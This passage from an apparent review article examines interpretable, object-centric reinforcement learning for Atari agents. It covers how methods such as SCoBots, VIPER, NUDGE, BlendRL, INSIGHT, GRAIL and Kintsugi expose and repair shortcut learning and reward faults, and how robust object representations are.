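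With the opponent hidden, both agents with relative coordinates played as well as before, although they had trained only with it visible. They had evidently learned to return the ball without needing to see the opponent. Both agents with absolute coordinates collapsed, but the pixel agent did not, unlike the one Delfosse and colleagues tested.

Relative coordinates do not always prevent the shortcut, since SCoBots had relative positions too and still failed this test. However, SCoBots also received many other quantities and trained for half as many frames, and either difference could have affected which cue they learned.

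How the program represents a missing object may matter too. If it replaces the object's coordinates with zeros, the object appears to be in the top left corner of the screen in absolute coordinates, but at the agent's own paddle in relative ones. An opponent that seems to be in the corner might badly disrupt a network that uses both the ball and the opponent, while one that seems level with the agent's paddle might disrupt it much less. Stopping the opponent instead of hiding it would avoid this problem, but Derstroff and colleagues did not test this.

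## How is the choice of action made readable, and what does it cost?

An agent's decisions can be hard to follow even when its inputs are readable. In SCoBots, the distances and velocities go into a neural network with two hidden layers of 64 units each. The connections between these layers alone have 4,096 weights, and the quantities they combine have no names. Even someone who knew every input and weight would have trouble saying under what conditions the paddle moves up.

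One way to make the choice of action readable is to train a neural network first and then fit a simpler policy that imitates it. Another is to train a readable policy, made of rules or formulas, from the start.

### Copying a network into a tree

The obvious way to copy a network is to fit a decision tree to the states and actions recorded from its games, but the tree won't learn to recover from its own occasional mistakes. In Pong, a mistake can leave the paddle where the network would never have put it, and the recordings contain no such states.

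VIPER, the method that Delfosse and colleagues use for SCoBots, deals with this by having the tree play too. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, set out the procedure:

1. The trained network, called the teacher, plays some games, and the program records each state with the teacher's action.
2. The program draws a sample of these records, in which states where a wrong action is costly appear more often, and fits a tree to it.
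3. The tree plays the next games. For every state it reaches, the program records what the teacher would have done there.
4. The program adds the new records to all the earlier ones and returns to step 2.
5. After a set number of rounds, the program keeps the best of the trees.

The weight of a state in step 2 is

$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

where Q(s, a) is the return the teacher expects if it takes action a and then plays as usual, and V(s) is the return it expects from its own choice. The invented values below are for two moments in Pong.

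| Situation | Q for up | Q for stay | Q for down | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball has just left the agent's paddle | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| Ball is about to pass above the agent's paddle | 0.60 | −0.85 | −0.90 | 1.50 |

A record of the dangerous moment is 75 times as likely to enter the sample, so the tree uses its limited number of tests mainly to get such moments right. This matters because how often a copy agrees with its teacher is a poor guide to how well it plays. Bastani and colleagues construct an example in which one policy disagrees with the teacher in hardly any states but gets no reward, while another disagrees in a sizeable share of states and gets almost as much reward as the teacher.

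PPO, the algorithm used to train SCoBots, does not estimate a return for every action. For teachers without these estimates, Bastani and colleagues replace Q with the logarithm of each action's probability. The weight then depends on how low a probability the network assigns to its least likely action, which may differ from how many points that action would lose.

VIPER needs only the teacher's outputs, so the teacher can come from any single-agent learning algorithm, as *MAVIPER* (2022) notes. ECLAIRE, introduced in *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks* (2021), also uses the network's hidden layers. It builds classifiers in parallel from the activity of these layers and merges them into a single set of if-then rules. On six tasks, it produced fewer and more accurate rules than earlier methods that use hidden layers.

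ECLAIRE was built for classification, where a wrong answer does not affect the next input. It has no step in which the rules are used to play and the teacher corrects the resulting actions, and it does not give extra weight to states where a mistake does more harm. This may be one reason for its uneven results with the agents of Grandien and colleagues, where turning a network into rules lost between 1.4 and 32.8 points even with true object positions.

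### How well SCoBots play

Delfosse and colleagues trained SCoBots on nine Atari games, with 20 million frames and three runs for each. They report that the agents do at least as well as pixel agents on every game and better on Asterix, Boxing, Kangaroo, Seaquest and Tennis. In the table, "guided" means people removed concepts they considered unimportant and, in some games, added their own rewards. The last column gives the pixel agent's scores under an older version of the game settings.

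| Game | Pixel agent | SCoBots | Guided SCoBots | Pixel agent, older settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 2,127 | 5,080 | 5,043 | 10,433 |
| Bowling | 102 | 107 | 137 | 51 |
| Boxing | 90.3 | 97.1 | 69.0 | 99.5 |
| Freeway | 33.6 | 32.8 | 32.9 | 33.6 |
| Kangaroo | 790 | 2,777 | 4,050 | 13,297 |
| Pong | 16.4 | 17.2 | 17.5 | 20.9 |
| Seaquest | 837 | 1,055 | 2,411 | 1,262 |
| Skiing | −23,004 | −23,004 | −6,530 | −22,983 |
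| Tennis | −0.9 | 2.4 | 0.0 | −1.2 |

The claim roughly holds for the unguided agents, although guidance lowered the Boxing score by 28 points. The largest leads, in Asterix and Kangaroo, are weaker evidence for SCoBots than they seem, because the conditions of the comparison evidently hurt the pixel agent a great deal. Under the older settings, the pixel agent scores about five times as much in Asterix and 17 times as much in Kangaroo as it does in this comparison. The newer settings make the game repeat the previous action a quarter of the time, whatever the agent chooses. The pixel agents also trained without the usual limit on the size of each reward, to match SCoBots. There are no SCoBots scores under the older conditions.

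The raw scores also don't list the networks and trees separately, so they don't show how much performance distillation lost in each game. That loss depends on whether a tree can represent the teacher's policy. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) warns that methods such as VIPER produce poor policies when the tree can't. Supplying relational concepts helps because a tree can't compute them itself.

### Reading a tree

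The tree that Delfosse and colleagues obtained for Skiing shows the method at its best. For example, if the skier is at 60 and the left flag at 80, the signed distance is 20 pixels, above the tree's threshold of 15, so the agent steers right, for a reason a human skier might also give. This tree came from a guided agent, which also earned rewards for approaching the flags and for speed. Without guidance, SCoBots skied worse than random play, which scores −17,098.

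A whole tree is harder to understand than one path through it. The complete SCoBots tree for Pong that Emunds and colleagues print has 31 tests, but no decision uses more than ten of them, so a single move is fairly easy to trace. But to predict how the agent would play against a different opponent, a reader has to work through all the branches.

One test subtracts the ball's horizontal position from the height of the agent's paddle, a difference with no obvious meaning in the game. The thresholds are in rescaled units such as −1.20 rather than pixels. Four of the 31 tests lead to the same action whatever their result, so deleting them would not change how the agent plays.

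Pong is one of the simplest Atari games, and trees can get much bigger. Bastani and colleagues wanted trees that software could check, and they call trees of fewer than 1,000 nodes relatively small. Theirs are about a tenth of the size of those from DAGGER, the imitation method on which VIPER builds. In a simplified Pong with a wall in place of the opponent, their program searched all allowed starting positions and found one from which the tree would lose. After they made the paddle slightly longer, they could prove that the tree never loses. A solver can handle hundreds of nodes, but a person probably could not keep them in mind.

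Some of this bulk is avoidable. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) shows that VIPER does not find the best trade-off between a tree's size and its performance. But even the smallest tree that plays well may be large, because moving a joystick many times a second involves a lot of detail.

### Training rules instead of copying a network

Training the tree directly on the reward would be simpler, but gradient-based training works poorly on an ordinary decision tree. Moving a threshold from 15 pixels to 15.1 usually changes no action, so there is usually no gradient to show which way to adjust it. A common solution is a differentiable decision tree, in which each test compares a weighted sum of all the inputs with a threshold and gives a number between 0 and 1 instead of a yes or no. If the number is 0.6, the left branch contributes 60 per cent to the decision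 and the right branch 40 per cent.

A soft decision tree can be trained like a neural network, but it is no longer a chain of yes-or-no questions. Graf and Emami (2024) encountered this trade-off in *Three Pathways to Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Interpretable Model and Policy Networks*, where they used soft trees and soft logic to control heating and cooling in simulated buildings. They describe it as "the more learnable, the less interpretable".

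Delfosse, Dhami and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable and Explainable Logical Policies via Neurally Guided Symbolic Abstraction*, soften logical rules in a similar way. Their system, NUDGE, uses first-order rules, which can refer to "a key" or "an enemy" without naming a particular one, so the same rule works for any number of enemies. One of its rules for a small platform game says to go right if

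- object 1 is the agent,
- object 2 is a key,
- the agent does not have the key, and
- object 2 is to the right of object 1.

A function gives each condition a truth value between 0 and 1. Suppose the values are 1.0, 0.9, 1.0 and 0.8. If "and" means multiplication, a common choice in soft logic, the rule gets 0.72. Another rule may recommend going right for a different reason, such as reaching a door. For each action, NUDGE combines the values of all its rules into roughly the largest one, then turns the results into probabilities.

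The number of possible rules grows exponentially with the number of objects and relations, so NUDGE uses a trained network to narrow the search. Starting from very general rules, it adds one condition at a time and keeps the rules whose choices best match the network's. PPO then adjusts the rules' weights to increase the reward, so the final policy doesn't have to imitate the network.

NUDGE depends heavily on having the right relations for the game. In Seaquest, Emunds and colleagues found that NUDGE, with 16 rules about enemies, missiles, divers and oxygen, averaged 47 points, compared with 915 for an object-based PPO agent. In Kangaroo, NUDGE scored 1,522 points, compared with 550 for the PPO agent.

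### Mixing rules with a network

Rules are well suited to plans such as climbing a ladder, but clumsy at dodging a coconut. *BlendRL* (2024) therefore combines a rule-based policy, which uses the object list Z, with a neural policy, which uses the pixels X:

$$\pi = \beta\,\pi_{\text{neural}}(X) + (1-\beta)\,\pi_{\text{logic}}(Z)$$

The network's weight, β, changes with the situation, and rules can set it. In Kangaroo, these rules give more weight to the network when a monkey or a thrown coconut is close, and to the logic when nothing is nearby. Suppose β is 0.9, and the network gives "right" a probability of 0.1 while the logic gives it 0.8. The agent then goes right with a probability of 0.09 + 0.08 = 0.17. A term in the training objective rewards intermediate values of β, which discourages the agent from relying entirely on one policy. A language model helps to write both the rules that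 set β and the logic's rules for choosing actions.

In the tests by Emunds and colleagues, BlendRL scored 2,139 points in Seaquest, far more than NUDGE, although its results varied widely between runs. The drawback is that a person can read when the network is in control but not what it will do. In Kangaroo, the network takes control near monkeys, so a person can't read how it decides to punch them, which is the behaviour people would most like to understand.

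### Formulas and explanations in words

*End-to-End Neuro-Symbolic Reinforcement Learning with Textual Explanations* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduces INSIGHT, a system that represents a policy with formulas instead of rules. Pretrained vision models first mark the objects in about 10,000 frames of each game, and a small network learns from these examples to predict the objects' coordinates. A neural policy then plays the game while a formula-based policy learns to imitate it. The formulas can contain sums, products, squares and cubes of coordinates, and a penalty pushes unneeded coefficients towards zero.

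INSIGHT trains all its components together, so the reward also improves the object extractor. In the five games for which the main text gives coordinate errors, joint training gave more accurate positions for the objects used in the formulas than a fixed extractor did. Grandien and colleagues instead trained their components separately.

The table gives average scores after 10 million steps for the six games in which Luo and colleagues also have results for NUDGE.

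| Game | INSIGHT | Neural agent | NUDGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 20.9 | 20.4 | −7.2 |
| Enduro | 844 | 677 | 2.4 |
| Space Invaders | 1,233 | 1,185 | 80 |
| Seaquest | 2,666 | 1,805 | 0 |
| Breakout | 410 | 260 | 3.4 |
| Freeway | 32.7 | 28.7 | 21.4 |

INSIGHT also roughly matched the neural agent in the other three games, and in a driving simulator it succeeded in 63 per cent of attempts compared with 49. These are good results for a policy that starts from pixels. The comparison with NUDGE is less fair, because for most of these games Luo and colleagues adapted NUDGE's original Asterix rule templates.

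An explicit formula can still be hard to understand. Emunds and colleagues print an INSIGHT policy for Pong whose formula for one "down" action has more than 20 terms, many of them products of paddle heights from different frames. Luo and colleagues had GPT-4 explain such formulas in words. In their Pong example, the explanation correctly identified influential variables, but it described the paddle's movement wrongly in one frame and included the claim that "up" becomes less likely as the paddle rises, which is hard to establish from the formulas. The explanation also showed that the decision was more sensitive to the opponent's paddle than to the ball, so a separate research group found signs of the same shortcut in a different kind of policy.

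### Who decides what "close to" means?

The meaning of the rules in NUDGE and BlendRL depends on the functions that calculate the truth values, even though the rules look self-explanatory. Someone has to decide how many pixels count as "close". Even "left of" varies from game to game. In Kangaroo, being left of a ladder is only useful on the same platform, while in Seaquest a submarine can be left of a diver at any depth. In Skiing, being left of a flag matters only while the flag is still ahead.

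GRAIL, which Shindo and colleagues presented in April 2026, learns these functions. It keeps BlendRL's design but gives each relation its own small neural network. The input is the offset between two objects, divided by the width and height of the screen, and the output is a truth value between 0 and 1. Training on reward alone could produce a useful function with the wrong name, since nothing stops the agent from swapping "left" and "right". So a language model first writes a general definition of each relation as a short program. GRAIL compares the learned function with this program at 49 × 49 offsets and adds a penalty for the differences:

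$$L = L_{\text{BlendRL}} + \Bigl(1-\gamma\,\frac{t}{T}\Bigr)\,c\,L_{\text{align}}$$

Here $L_{\text{align}}$ measures the disagreement, c sets the strength of the penalty, t is the current training step, and T is the total number of steps. If γ is 1, the penalty shrinks to zero by the end of training. The definition thus gives the agent a starting point that it can later correct using the reward.

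Training has two stages, because an agent can't learn which rules are useful until it has learned what their relations mean. The first stage removes the enemies, turns off the neural policy, fixes the rule weights, and rewards only major goals such as reaching the joey. In the second stage, the agent keeps the relations it has learned and trains a new neural policy on the full game. The table gives the first-stage scores for two of the three games.

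| Source of the relations' meanings | Kangaroo | Seaquest |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 3,683 | 983 |
| GPT-4o's definitions, unchanged | 1,112 | 783 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet's definitions, unchanged | 910 | 559 |
| Learned from reward alone | 1,280 | 953 |
| GRAIL with GPT-4o's definitions | 3,540 | 874 |
| GRAIL with Claude 4 Sonnet's definitions | 3,625 | 981 |

In Kangaroo, neither the language models' definitions nor the reward was enough by itself, but together they nearly matched the experts. In Seaquest, reward alone did about as well as GRAIL, so the definitions mainly help keep the names accurate there. In Skiing, GRAIL did slightly better than the unchanged definitions when Claude wrote them and slightly worse when GPT-4o did. Both language models are old, and newer ones might write definitions that need less correction.

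The results in the full games are mixed. In Kangaroo, GRAIL with Claude's definitions had the highest score, 8,155, but reached the joey only 0.79 times per game, compared with 3.48 for BlendRL with expert definitions. In Seaquest, BlendRL had the highest score, 4,706, but never rescued all six divers, while GRAIL with GPT-4o's definitions did so about once per game. Better-grounded relations evidently do not determine whether an agent pursues points or the goal people had in mind.

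Learned meanings also make the rules harder to interpret. During training in Kangaroo, the agent reached more goals as its relations moved away from the language model's definitions. "Left of the ladder" came to mean roughly "left of the ladder and on its platform", which is sensible, but a reader would not know this without a map of the function's values. Some learned meanings were wrong. In some runs, "left of the ladder" also applied to a ladder on another platform, and "on the ladder" was biased towards the top platform, where the reward is high.

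In Seaquest, GRAIL's learned concept of "close to an enemy" stretched horizontally, which makes sense because enemies swim in from the sides. It is unclear when the agent learned this, since the first stage has no enemies and the second is supposed to leave the relations unchanged. People or language models still supply the list of relations, the rules and the object lists, so GRAIL removes only part of the manual work.

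### Readable goals, unreadable moves

Emunds and colleagues argue that rules become unmanageable because they have to control every joystick movement. In their system, NEXUS, readable rules only choose a skill, and a neural network carries it out. In the complete rule set for Seaquest, the submarine surfaces if its oxygen is low or it has collected all the divers. Otherwise it fights if an enemy is close, rescues a diver if one is available, and fights if neither applies. In a more flexible version, the rules only determine which skills are allowed, and a network picks one of them.

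The table compares these rule sets with the action-level policies. The SCoBots tree plays Pong and the others play Seaquest, so their sizes are only roughly comparable.

| Policy | Size | Checks per decision | What a network still decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCoBots tree | 31 tests | at most 10 | nothing |
| NUDGE | 16 rules with 46 conditions | 23.6 on average | nothing |
| NEXUS, fixed rules | 4 rules with 4 conditions | 3 on average | every movement |
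| NEXUS, flexible rules | 2 rules with 3 conditions | 2.5 on average | every movement and which allowed skill to use |

The averages assume that every outcome is equally common and that a reader goes through the rules in order. They understate how much a reader must check for NUDGE, which weighs all its rules at once, so reproducing a decision would require evaluating all 46 conditions. The figures for NEXUS leave out the networks that control movement. Its rules can explain why the submarine is looking for a diver but not why it has just turned left, and they would not reveal a shortcut inside the rescue skill.

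With fixed rules, NEXUS scored higher than NUDGE in Seaquest (2,229 points against 47) but lower in Kangaroo (1,030 against 1,522). It beat the object-based PPO agent in both games, partly because each of its skills has its own reward function, which provides knowledge the PPO agent lacked. GPT-4o drafted the skills, rewards and rules for these two games from the game manuals, and the researchers then corrected thresholds, reordered rules and rebalanced the rewards.

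Counting conditions is only a substitute for testing readability with people. Emunds and colleagues leave a user study for future work, and Luo and colleagues did not measure the quality of their explanations. A suitable test would show people a policy, change the game, and ask them to predict what the agent will do. A 31-test tree might be easier to predict than its size suggests if a few of its tests decide most moves, and a four-rule policy might be harder if the failures happen inside its skills.

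## Can a person find and remove a shortcut by reading the policy?

The clearest evidence that a person can do this comes from Pong, where Delfosse and colleagues found that their agent relied on the opponent's paddle and then trained a new agent without that shortcut. Their procedure had five steps:

1. Follow the tree's tests for a single move. In one frame where the agent moves up, the last test on the path asks whether the vertical distance between the two paddles exceeds 8.
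2. Run the same agent in a changed game, with the opponent hidden or stopped. If it plays much worse, the suspicion was probably right.
3. Delete the opponent from the list of objects.
4. Train a new network on the shorter list and distil a new tree from it.
5. Test the new agent in the original game and in the changed one.

Reading the tree can raise the suspicion of a shortcut, but confirming it takes a test in the changed game. The path that Delfosse and colleagues print for this move also contains four tests of the distance between the ball and the agent's paddle, so a reader could conclude that the agent was watching the ball. Counting tests does not help much either. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024) reports a Pong policy in which only one test in six involves the opponent, and it too played worse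 when the opponent stopped.

The repaired agent played ordinary Pong about as well as before, and it could also play with the opponent hidden. The second result was guaranteed, because hiding the opponent changes neither this agent's inputs nor how the opponent plays. The score in ordinary Pong is more informative. In that game, the agent wins by returning steep shots that the opponent struggles to reach, wherever the opponent is.

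### Deleting enough

Delfosse and colleagues say a person can delete objects, properties of objects, whole relational functions, the use of a function on a particular pair of objects, and actions. For Pong, they suggest removing the distance between the two paddles, but in the experiment they removed the opponent altogether. The difference matters because other quantities can substitute for a deleted one. In the invented frame from the first section, for example, deleting the distance would still leave the height of the agent's paddle (120) and the opponent's current and previous heights (94 and 92).

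| What the person deletes | What still gives the opponent away | Height the agent can recover |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between the paddles | The opponent's height | 94 |
| That distance and the opponent's current height | The opponent's previous height | 92 |
| Both heights and the distance | The midpoint between the paddles, at height 107 | 2 × 107 − 120 = 94 |
| The opponent as an object | Nothing calculated from its position | None |

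A neural network can do this arithmetic easily, so training could bring the shortcut back in another form. Deleting the object before the program computes any relations prevents this in Pong. Deletion would not be enough in a game where a second object moved with the first, so a person also needs to read the new tree.

### Editing the tree without retraining

Kohler and colleagues repaired their Pong policy by editing it directly. Their method, INTERPRETER, distils a network into a short Python program whose tests can compare two quantities, such as the heights of two objects. They replaced the opponent's height with the ball's and changed nothing else. The edited program played ordinary Pong as well as before and no longer got worse when the opponent stopped.

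Replacing the opponent's position with the ball's works because the two are correlated, which is also what made the shortcut possible. In the invented frame, the opponent is 26 pixels above the agent's paddle and the ball is 24 pixels above it, so a threshold chosen for one distance also suits the other. If the misleading cue had been a colour or a timer, no other quantity could simply have replaced it, and the policy would probably have needed retraining.

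They also edited a policy for Seaquest, where the agent shot enemies but rarely rescued divers. A new first line made the submarine go up whenever the first diver's horizontal coordinate was above zero. The share of games in which the agent saved at least one diver rose from 18.6 to 98.5 per cent. The agent had learned what the game's reward encouraged, rather than mistaking one cue for another, and the new line overrode that behaviour.

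### Rewards written in concepts

Relational concepts offer a second way to correct an agent, which is to change what it earns. Delfosse and colleagues add an extra reward to the game's own:

$$R^{\text{exp}}(\Gamma_t) = \sum_{g_t \in \Gamma_t} \alpha_{g_t}\, g_t$$

Here $\Gamma_t$ is the list of concept values at step t, and a person chooses the weight α for each concept, with most weights set to zero. For example, a negative weight on the distance between the ball and the agent's paddle penalises the agent for being far from the ball.

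In Pong, the extra reward gives the agent something to learn from before it can win points. An untrained agent playing at random hits a winning shot about once every 2,230 steps, compared with once every 820 steps when the extra reward draws its paddle towards the ball. Delfosse and colleagues add that agents trained this way did not rely on the opponent. That is plausible, because following the opponent's paddle now earns less reward than following the ball, but the difference is small since the two stay so close together.

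The weights must be chosen carefully. With a weight of −0.01, staying 24 pixels from the ball lowers the reward by 0.24 per step. Over the 60 or so steps of a typical point, with a discount factor of 0.99, the penalty adds up to about 11, whereas winning the point is worth only about 0.55 when discounted to the start of play. An agent trained on such a reward would learn mainly to stay level with the ball, even when a steeper shot from the edge of the paddle would win the point.

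### Kangaroo and Skiing

In Kangaroo, agents stay on the bottom floor and punch monkeys instead of climbing to the joey. Deleting the monkeys from the object list would not solve this, because punching would still earn points and the agent would no longer see a danger. Delfosse and colleagues instead rewarded movement along the route to the joey. The agent earns a reward of 1 for each pixel it moves right on the lowest floor and left on the next, with the direction alternating on the floors above. It earns 0.2 for each pixel it climbs.

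The guided agents completed the level in every test, while the pixel agents and the unguided SCoBots never did. The guided agents also scored more points than the unguided SCoBots, so the unguided SCoBots had not found the best way to collect points. Poor exploration probably contributed to their failure, along with the misleading reward.

This repair might create a new shortcut. Because the agent is rewarded for going right on the lowest floor, it could learn to go right without learning to look for the ladder, much as the CoinRun agents learned to run to the end of the level. Moving the ladders would show whether the agent had learned this shortcut.

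Skiing has a different fault. Its reward favours the right behaviour but comes too late for the agent to work out which movements earned it. The skier loses between 3 and 7 points at every step, depending on the time elapsed, and the reward for passing between pairs of flags arrives only at the end of the run. Delfosse and colleagues first added a reward for being close to both flags of the next pair, and the agent learned to stop between them. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward repeated at every step is worth up to 100 times its size, so standing still there earned more reward than skiing on.

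Delfosse and colleagues corrected this by also rewarding downhill speed. The main text of their paper also describes rewarding the agent for the change in its distance from the flags instead of the distance itself, so that a skier who stands still gets no reward. They say that the guided agents reached human scores, though the agents' average human-normalised score was 83 per cent.

Both faults came from the reward and not from a misleading cue, so neither is a shortcut like the one in Pong. Readable concepts help here because they make a new reward easy to write, but people could have noticed both faults by watching the agents play.

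### What the person has to know

Someone who reads a tree has to decide which of its concepts should not be there, because the tree does not show this. In Pong, the opponent's position is relevant, since a good player uses it to aim. Deleting it did no harm because the built-in opponent is easy to beat with steep shots, but it might hurt performance against a better opponent.

In Boxing, human judgement seems to have made the agent worse. Delfosse and colleagues removed the boxers' previous positions and velocities, apparently considering them unimportant, and the average score fell from 97 to 69. Without those quantities, the agent could no longer tell which way its opponent was moving. Grandien and colleagues trained networks in Boxing with true object positions, and these also did worse with the concepts people had selected than with the full set, so the drop in score was probably not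 due to chance.

The Pong shortcut is also a favourable example because the game has only three moving objects. Once someone suspected the opponent's paddle, it was easy to check that the paddle follows the ball. In a game with 20 objects, a reader would have many more possible shortcuts to consider and would find it harder to judge which objects predict success only by coincidence.

### Do people find the faults?

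No published study appears to have measured how many people find a hidden shortcut when given a readable policy. The people who discovered the shortcut in Pong had designed the agent. Several studies address related questions.

Kohler and colleagues had 19 machine learning practitioners rate Pong policies from INTERPRETER, SCoBots, NUDGE and INSIGHT. The participants judged how well they could tell which inputs mattered, how the policy used them, and whether the agent acted for the right reasons. INTERPRETER got the highest ratings on all three, but nobody checked whether the participants had understood the policies correctly.

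Such opinions can be badly wrong. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained pixel-based agents to play Ms. Pac-Man, each with one of four goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, or losing a life as fast as possible. They showed 100 people explanations of the agents' decisions and asked which goal each agent was pursuing. Random guesses would be right 25 per cent of the time.

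| Explanation | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Video of a similar situation from training | 53.0% |
| Forecast of the next 40 rewards | 34.9% |
| Description of the next action in words | 28.7% |
| Importance map | 22.5% |

Towers and colleagues conclude that only the videos helped people do better than chance across the goals. The reward forecasts worked mainly for the agent that was trying to lose a life, the only one with negative rewards. Participants were often overconfident, and their ratings of how well they understood an explanation were unrelated to their accuracy. With the descriptions of the next action, more confident answers were less accurate. The study tested explanations of pixel agents, so it does not show that people would do as badly with a tree, but it is a good reason not to rely on ratings like those for INTERPRETER.

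Studies of decision trees have mostly tested whether people can predict an agent's next action. In *Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021), 231 participants predicted more actions correctly from a tree than from a description in words, but those with little computing experience did better with a modified version of the text than with the tree. In *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), 15 participants traced policies for balancing a pole on a cart.

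Predicting a policy's action is much easier than finding a fault in the policy. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) asked 50 people to predict which action a decision tree would choose in four Ms. Pac-Man situations. The tree's tests have the form "feature 13 is at most 0.81", where feature 13 is one of 16 unnamed outputs of a vision network. A participant could follow every test correctly without learning whether the agent was reacting to a ghost or to the score display.

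*GANterfactual-RL* (2023) comes closer to testing whether a person can find a shortcut. Participants had to name up to two objects that mattered most to a Pac-Man agent's strategy, and some saw altered game images that illustrated what would change the agent's behaviour. The same task would work well with trees. Half the trees could come from agents with a known shortcut and half from repaired agents, because someone looking for a fault in a tree with 31 tests may well find something suspicious even if the tree has no fault.

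### Having a program check the repair

A language model can also look for faults and suggest repairs, which a separate program then tests. *Kintsugi* (Cao, Deng and colleagues, May 2026), whose authors include several of the same Darmstadt researchers, applies this to policies made of readable rules. After each round of play, the language model reads records of what happened and proposes a change in a fixed format. Each proposal specifies which part of the rule base to change, how to change it, and which failures the change should repair. One program rejects proposals that are malformed or refer to things that do not exist, and another plays test games with the rest.

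The test games come in two sets. The focused set F contains the kind of failure that the edit should repair, and the protected set P contains tasks that the policy must not get worse at. If M is the success rate, the checker replaces the old rule base K with the edited version K′ only if

$$M_P(K') \ge M_P(K) \quad\text{and}\quad M_F(K') > M_F(K)$$

It also accepts an edit that leaves success on the focused set unchanged if the edit improves a measure chosen beforehand, such as the number of invalid actions, and does not worsen performance on the protected set.

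Their main example comes from ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. The agent has brought an object to the right cabinet and keeps trying to put it inside, even though the cabinet is closed. The language model proposes a new rule: if the agent is holding the target object at its destination, and the destination is a closed container it can open, open it. The focused set consists of tasks with closed containers. The protected set includes open containers, surfaces that cannot be opened, and tasks where the agent has to fetch something. The protected set is meant to catch cruder rules, such as always opening containers, which could help with closed cabinets but waste steps or produce invalid actions elsewhere.

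Starting with no rules for the tasks, the system learned to solve all 134 evaluation games in three rounds:

| Round | Edits accepted | New ability | Games solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | 8 | Find an object and put it somewhere | 41 |
| 2 | 2 | Examine an object under a lamp | 59 |
| 3 | 3 | Clean, heat or cool an object | 134 |

Performance never fell on any type of task the policy had already solved. The finished rules choose actions without a language model. They also solved all 100 tasks in TextCraft, a crafting game, and 52 per cent of those in WebShop, a simulated online shop. The best earlier agent in the comparison, which uses a language model during play, solved 95, 94 and 51 per cent on the three benchmarks.

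Cao and colleagues describe their 100 per cent results as covering a fixed set of games, not as open-ended generalisation. In a second ALFWorld run, with the older GPT-4o proposing the edits, the checker played all 134 evaluation games after every edit, so the games that measured the final result had also helped select the rules.

Kintsugi also depends on correct object states. ALFWorld gives the agent a text description of what it is holding and whether a cabinet is open. If a vision system misclassified a closed cabinet as open, the new rule would not apply and the agent would go back to pushing the object against the door. The language model might then add another rule to fix what was really a perception error. The system also needs ready-made skills to carry out the actions. In a robot simulation, it succeeded in 68 of 75 attempts but failed all five attempts to hang up a tool, because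 the available movements could not hold the parts in position.

The ALFWorld repairs supplied missing steps, which is easier than removing a shortcut because a missing step causes visible failures. An agent that follows the opponent's paddle wins at ordinary Pong, so the language model would see no failures to repair. The checker would also accept a rule based on that paddle if it raised the score. To expose the shortcut, someone would have to add games with a stationary opponent to the focused set. Once the policy could win those games, moving them to the protected set would stop later edits from bringing the shortcut back.

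## Does describing the scene as objects prevent shortcuts by itself?

Every repair in Pong began with someone suspecting which cue was misleading. If object-centric states prevented shortcuts by themselves, nobody would have to find the cue first. Several experiments are directly relevant because they run unrepaired object-based agents on altered games.

The HackAtari study, which showed how badly pixel agents cope with simplified games, also tested object-based agents. Colour changes barely affected them, but most gameplay changes still caused large drops in performance. SCoBots with decision trees did best, losing about 20 per cent overall and less than 30 per cent on 9 of 15 games. IMPALA, the most robust pixel agent, lost clearly more.

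That is a real advantage, but it is hard to attribute to the objects alone. SCoBots also receive relations, and a small tree does not use most of its inputs, so changes to those inputs cannot affect it. A modest average loss also does not mean that an agent uses the right cue in a particular game. In Pong, for example, the SCoBots trees had learned to follow the opponent.

### Masks instead of lists

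Going from an image to an object list changes two things at once: the background disappears, and numbers replace the picture. OCCAM (Object-Centric Attention via Masking), a method by Blüml, Dillies and colleagues, makes only the first change. An extractor locates the objects, a program blanks out everything else, and an ordinary convolutional network receives the result. Each object is still where it was on the screen. The method comes in four forms:

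| Form | What the network receives |
|---|---|
| Object masks | The objects' original pixels on a black background |
| Binary masks | White shapes on black, the same for every object |
| Class masks | Shapes filled with one shade for each category of object |
| Planes | A separate black-and-white image for each category |

For Pong, planes would show the ball and each paddle in separate images. The network can then tell the objects apart without relying on their colour or shape, but the input grows with the number of categories. Training with planes took 6 to 10 hours per run, compared with 2 to 4 hours for the masks and less than 2 for a list of coordinates.

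An earlier paper from another group, Davidson and Lake's *Investigating Simple Object Representations in Model-Free Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), used an approach similar to planes. They added hand-designed object images to Rainbow, an agent that combines several improvements to DQN, and the agent's score in Frostbite rose substantially. Separate images for each type of object worked better than masks that grouped several types. Davidson and Lake still did not expect objects alone to close the gap between such agents and people.

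To test OCCAM, the researchers trained PPO agents on 12 Atari games, giving each agent one of the four forms, the ordinary image, or a coordinate list from *OCAtari* as input. For each type of input, they trained three agents per game for 40 million frames each, then tested them on altered versions of the games without further training.

### New colours, same game

The table gives scores before and after changes that affect only a game's appearance. It leaves out class masks, which did about as well as binary masks in these four tests.

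| Game and change | Ordinary image | Object masks | Binary masks | Planes | Coordinate list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing, boxers in new colours | 96 → −2 | 97 → 77 | 99 → 96 | 99 → 98 | 100 → 100 |
| Breakout, paddle and ball redder | 290 → 52 | 324 → 171 | 360 → 349 | 380 → 374 | 49 → 47 |
| Riverraid, new colour scheme | 7,849 → 393 | 7,939 → 7,674 | 8,077 → 8,179 | 7,954 → 7,995 | 3,934 → 3,583 |
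| Amidar, enemies drawn as pigs | 565 → 555 | 491 → 352 | 520 → 531 | 526 → 108 | 199 → 322 |

Binary masks, planes and coordinate lists contain no colours, so a new colour can affect agents that use them only if it causes extraction errors. Their good results in the first three rows are therefore close to guaranteed. The results for object masks are more informative, because these masks remove the background but keep the objects' colours. In Boxing and Breakout they protected the agent only partly, so much of the benefit of the other forms comes from discarding colour rather than the background. In Riverraid, removing the background was almost enough, perhaps because the river and its banks fill so much of the screen.

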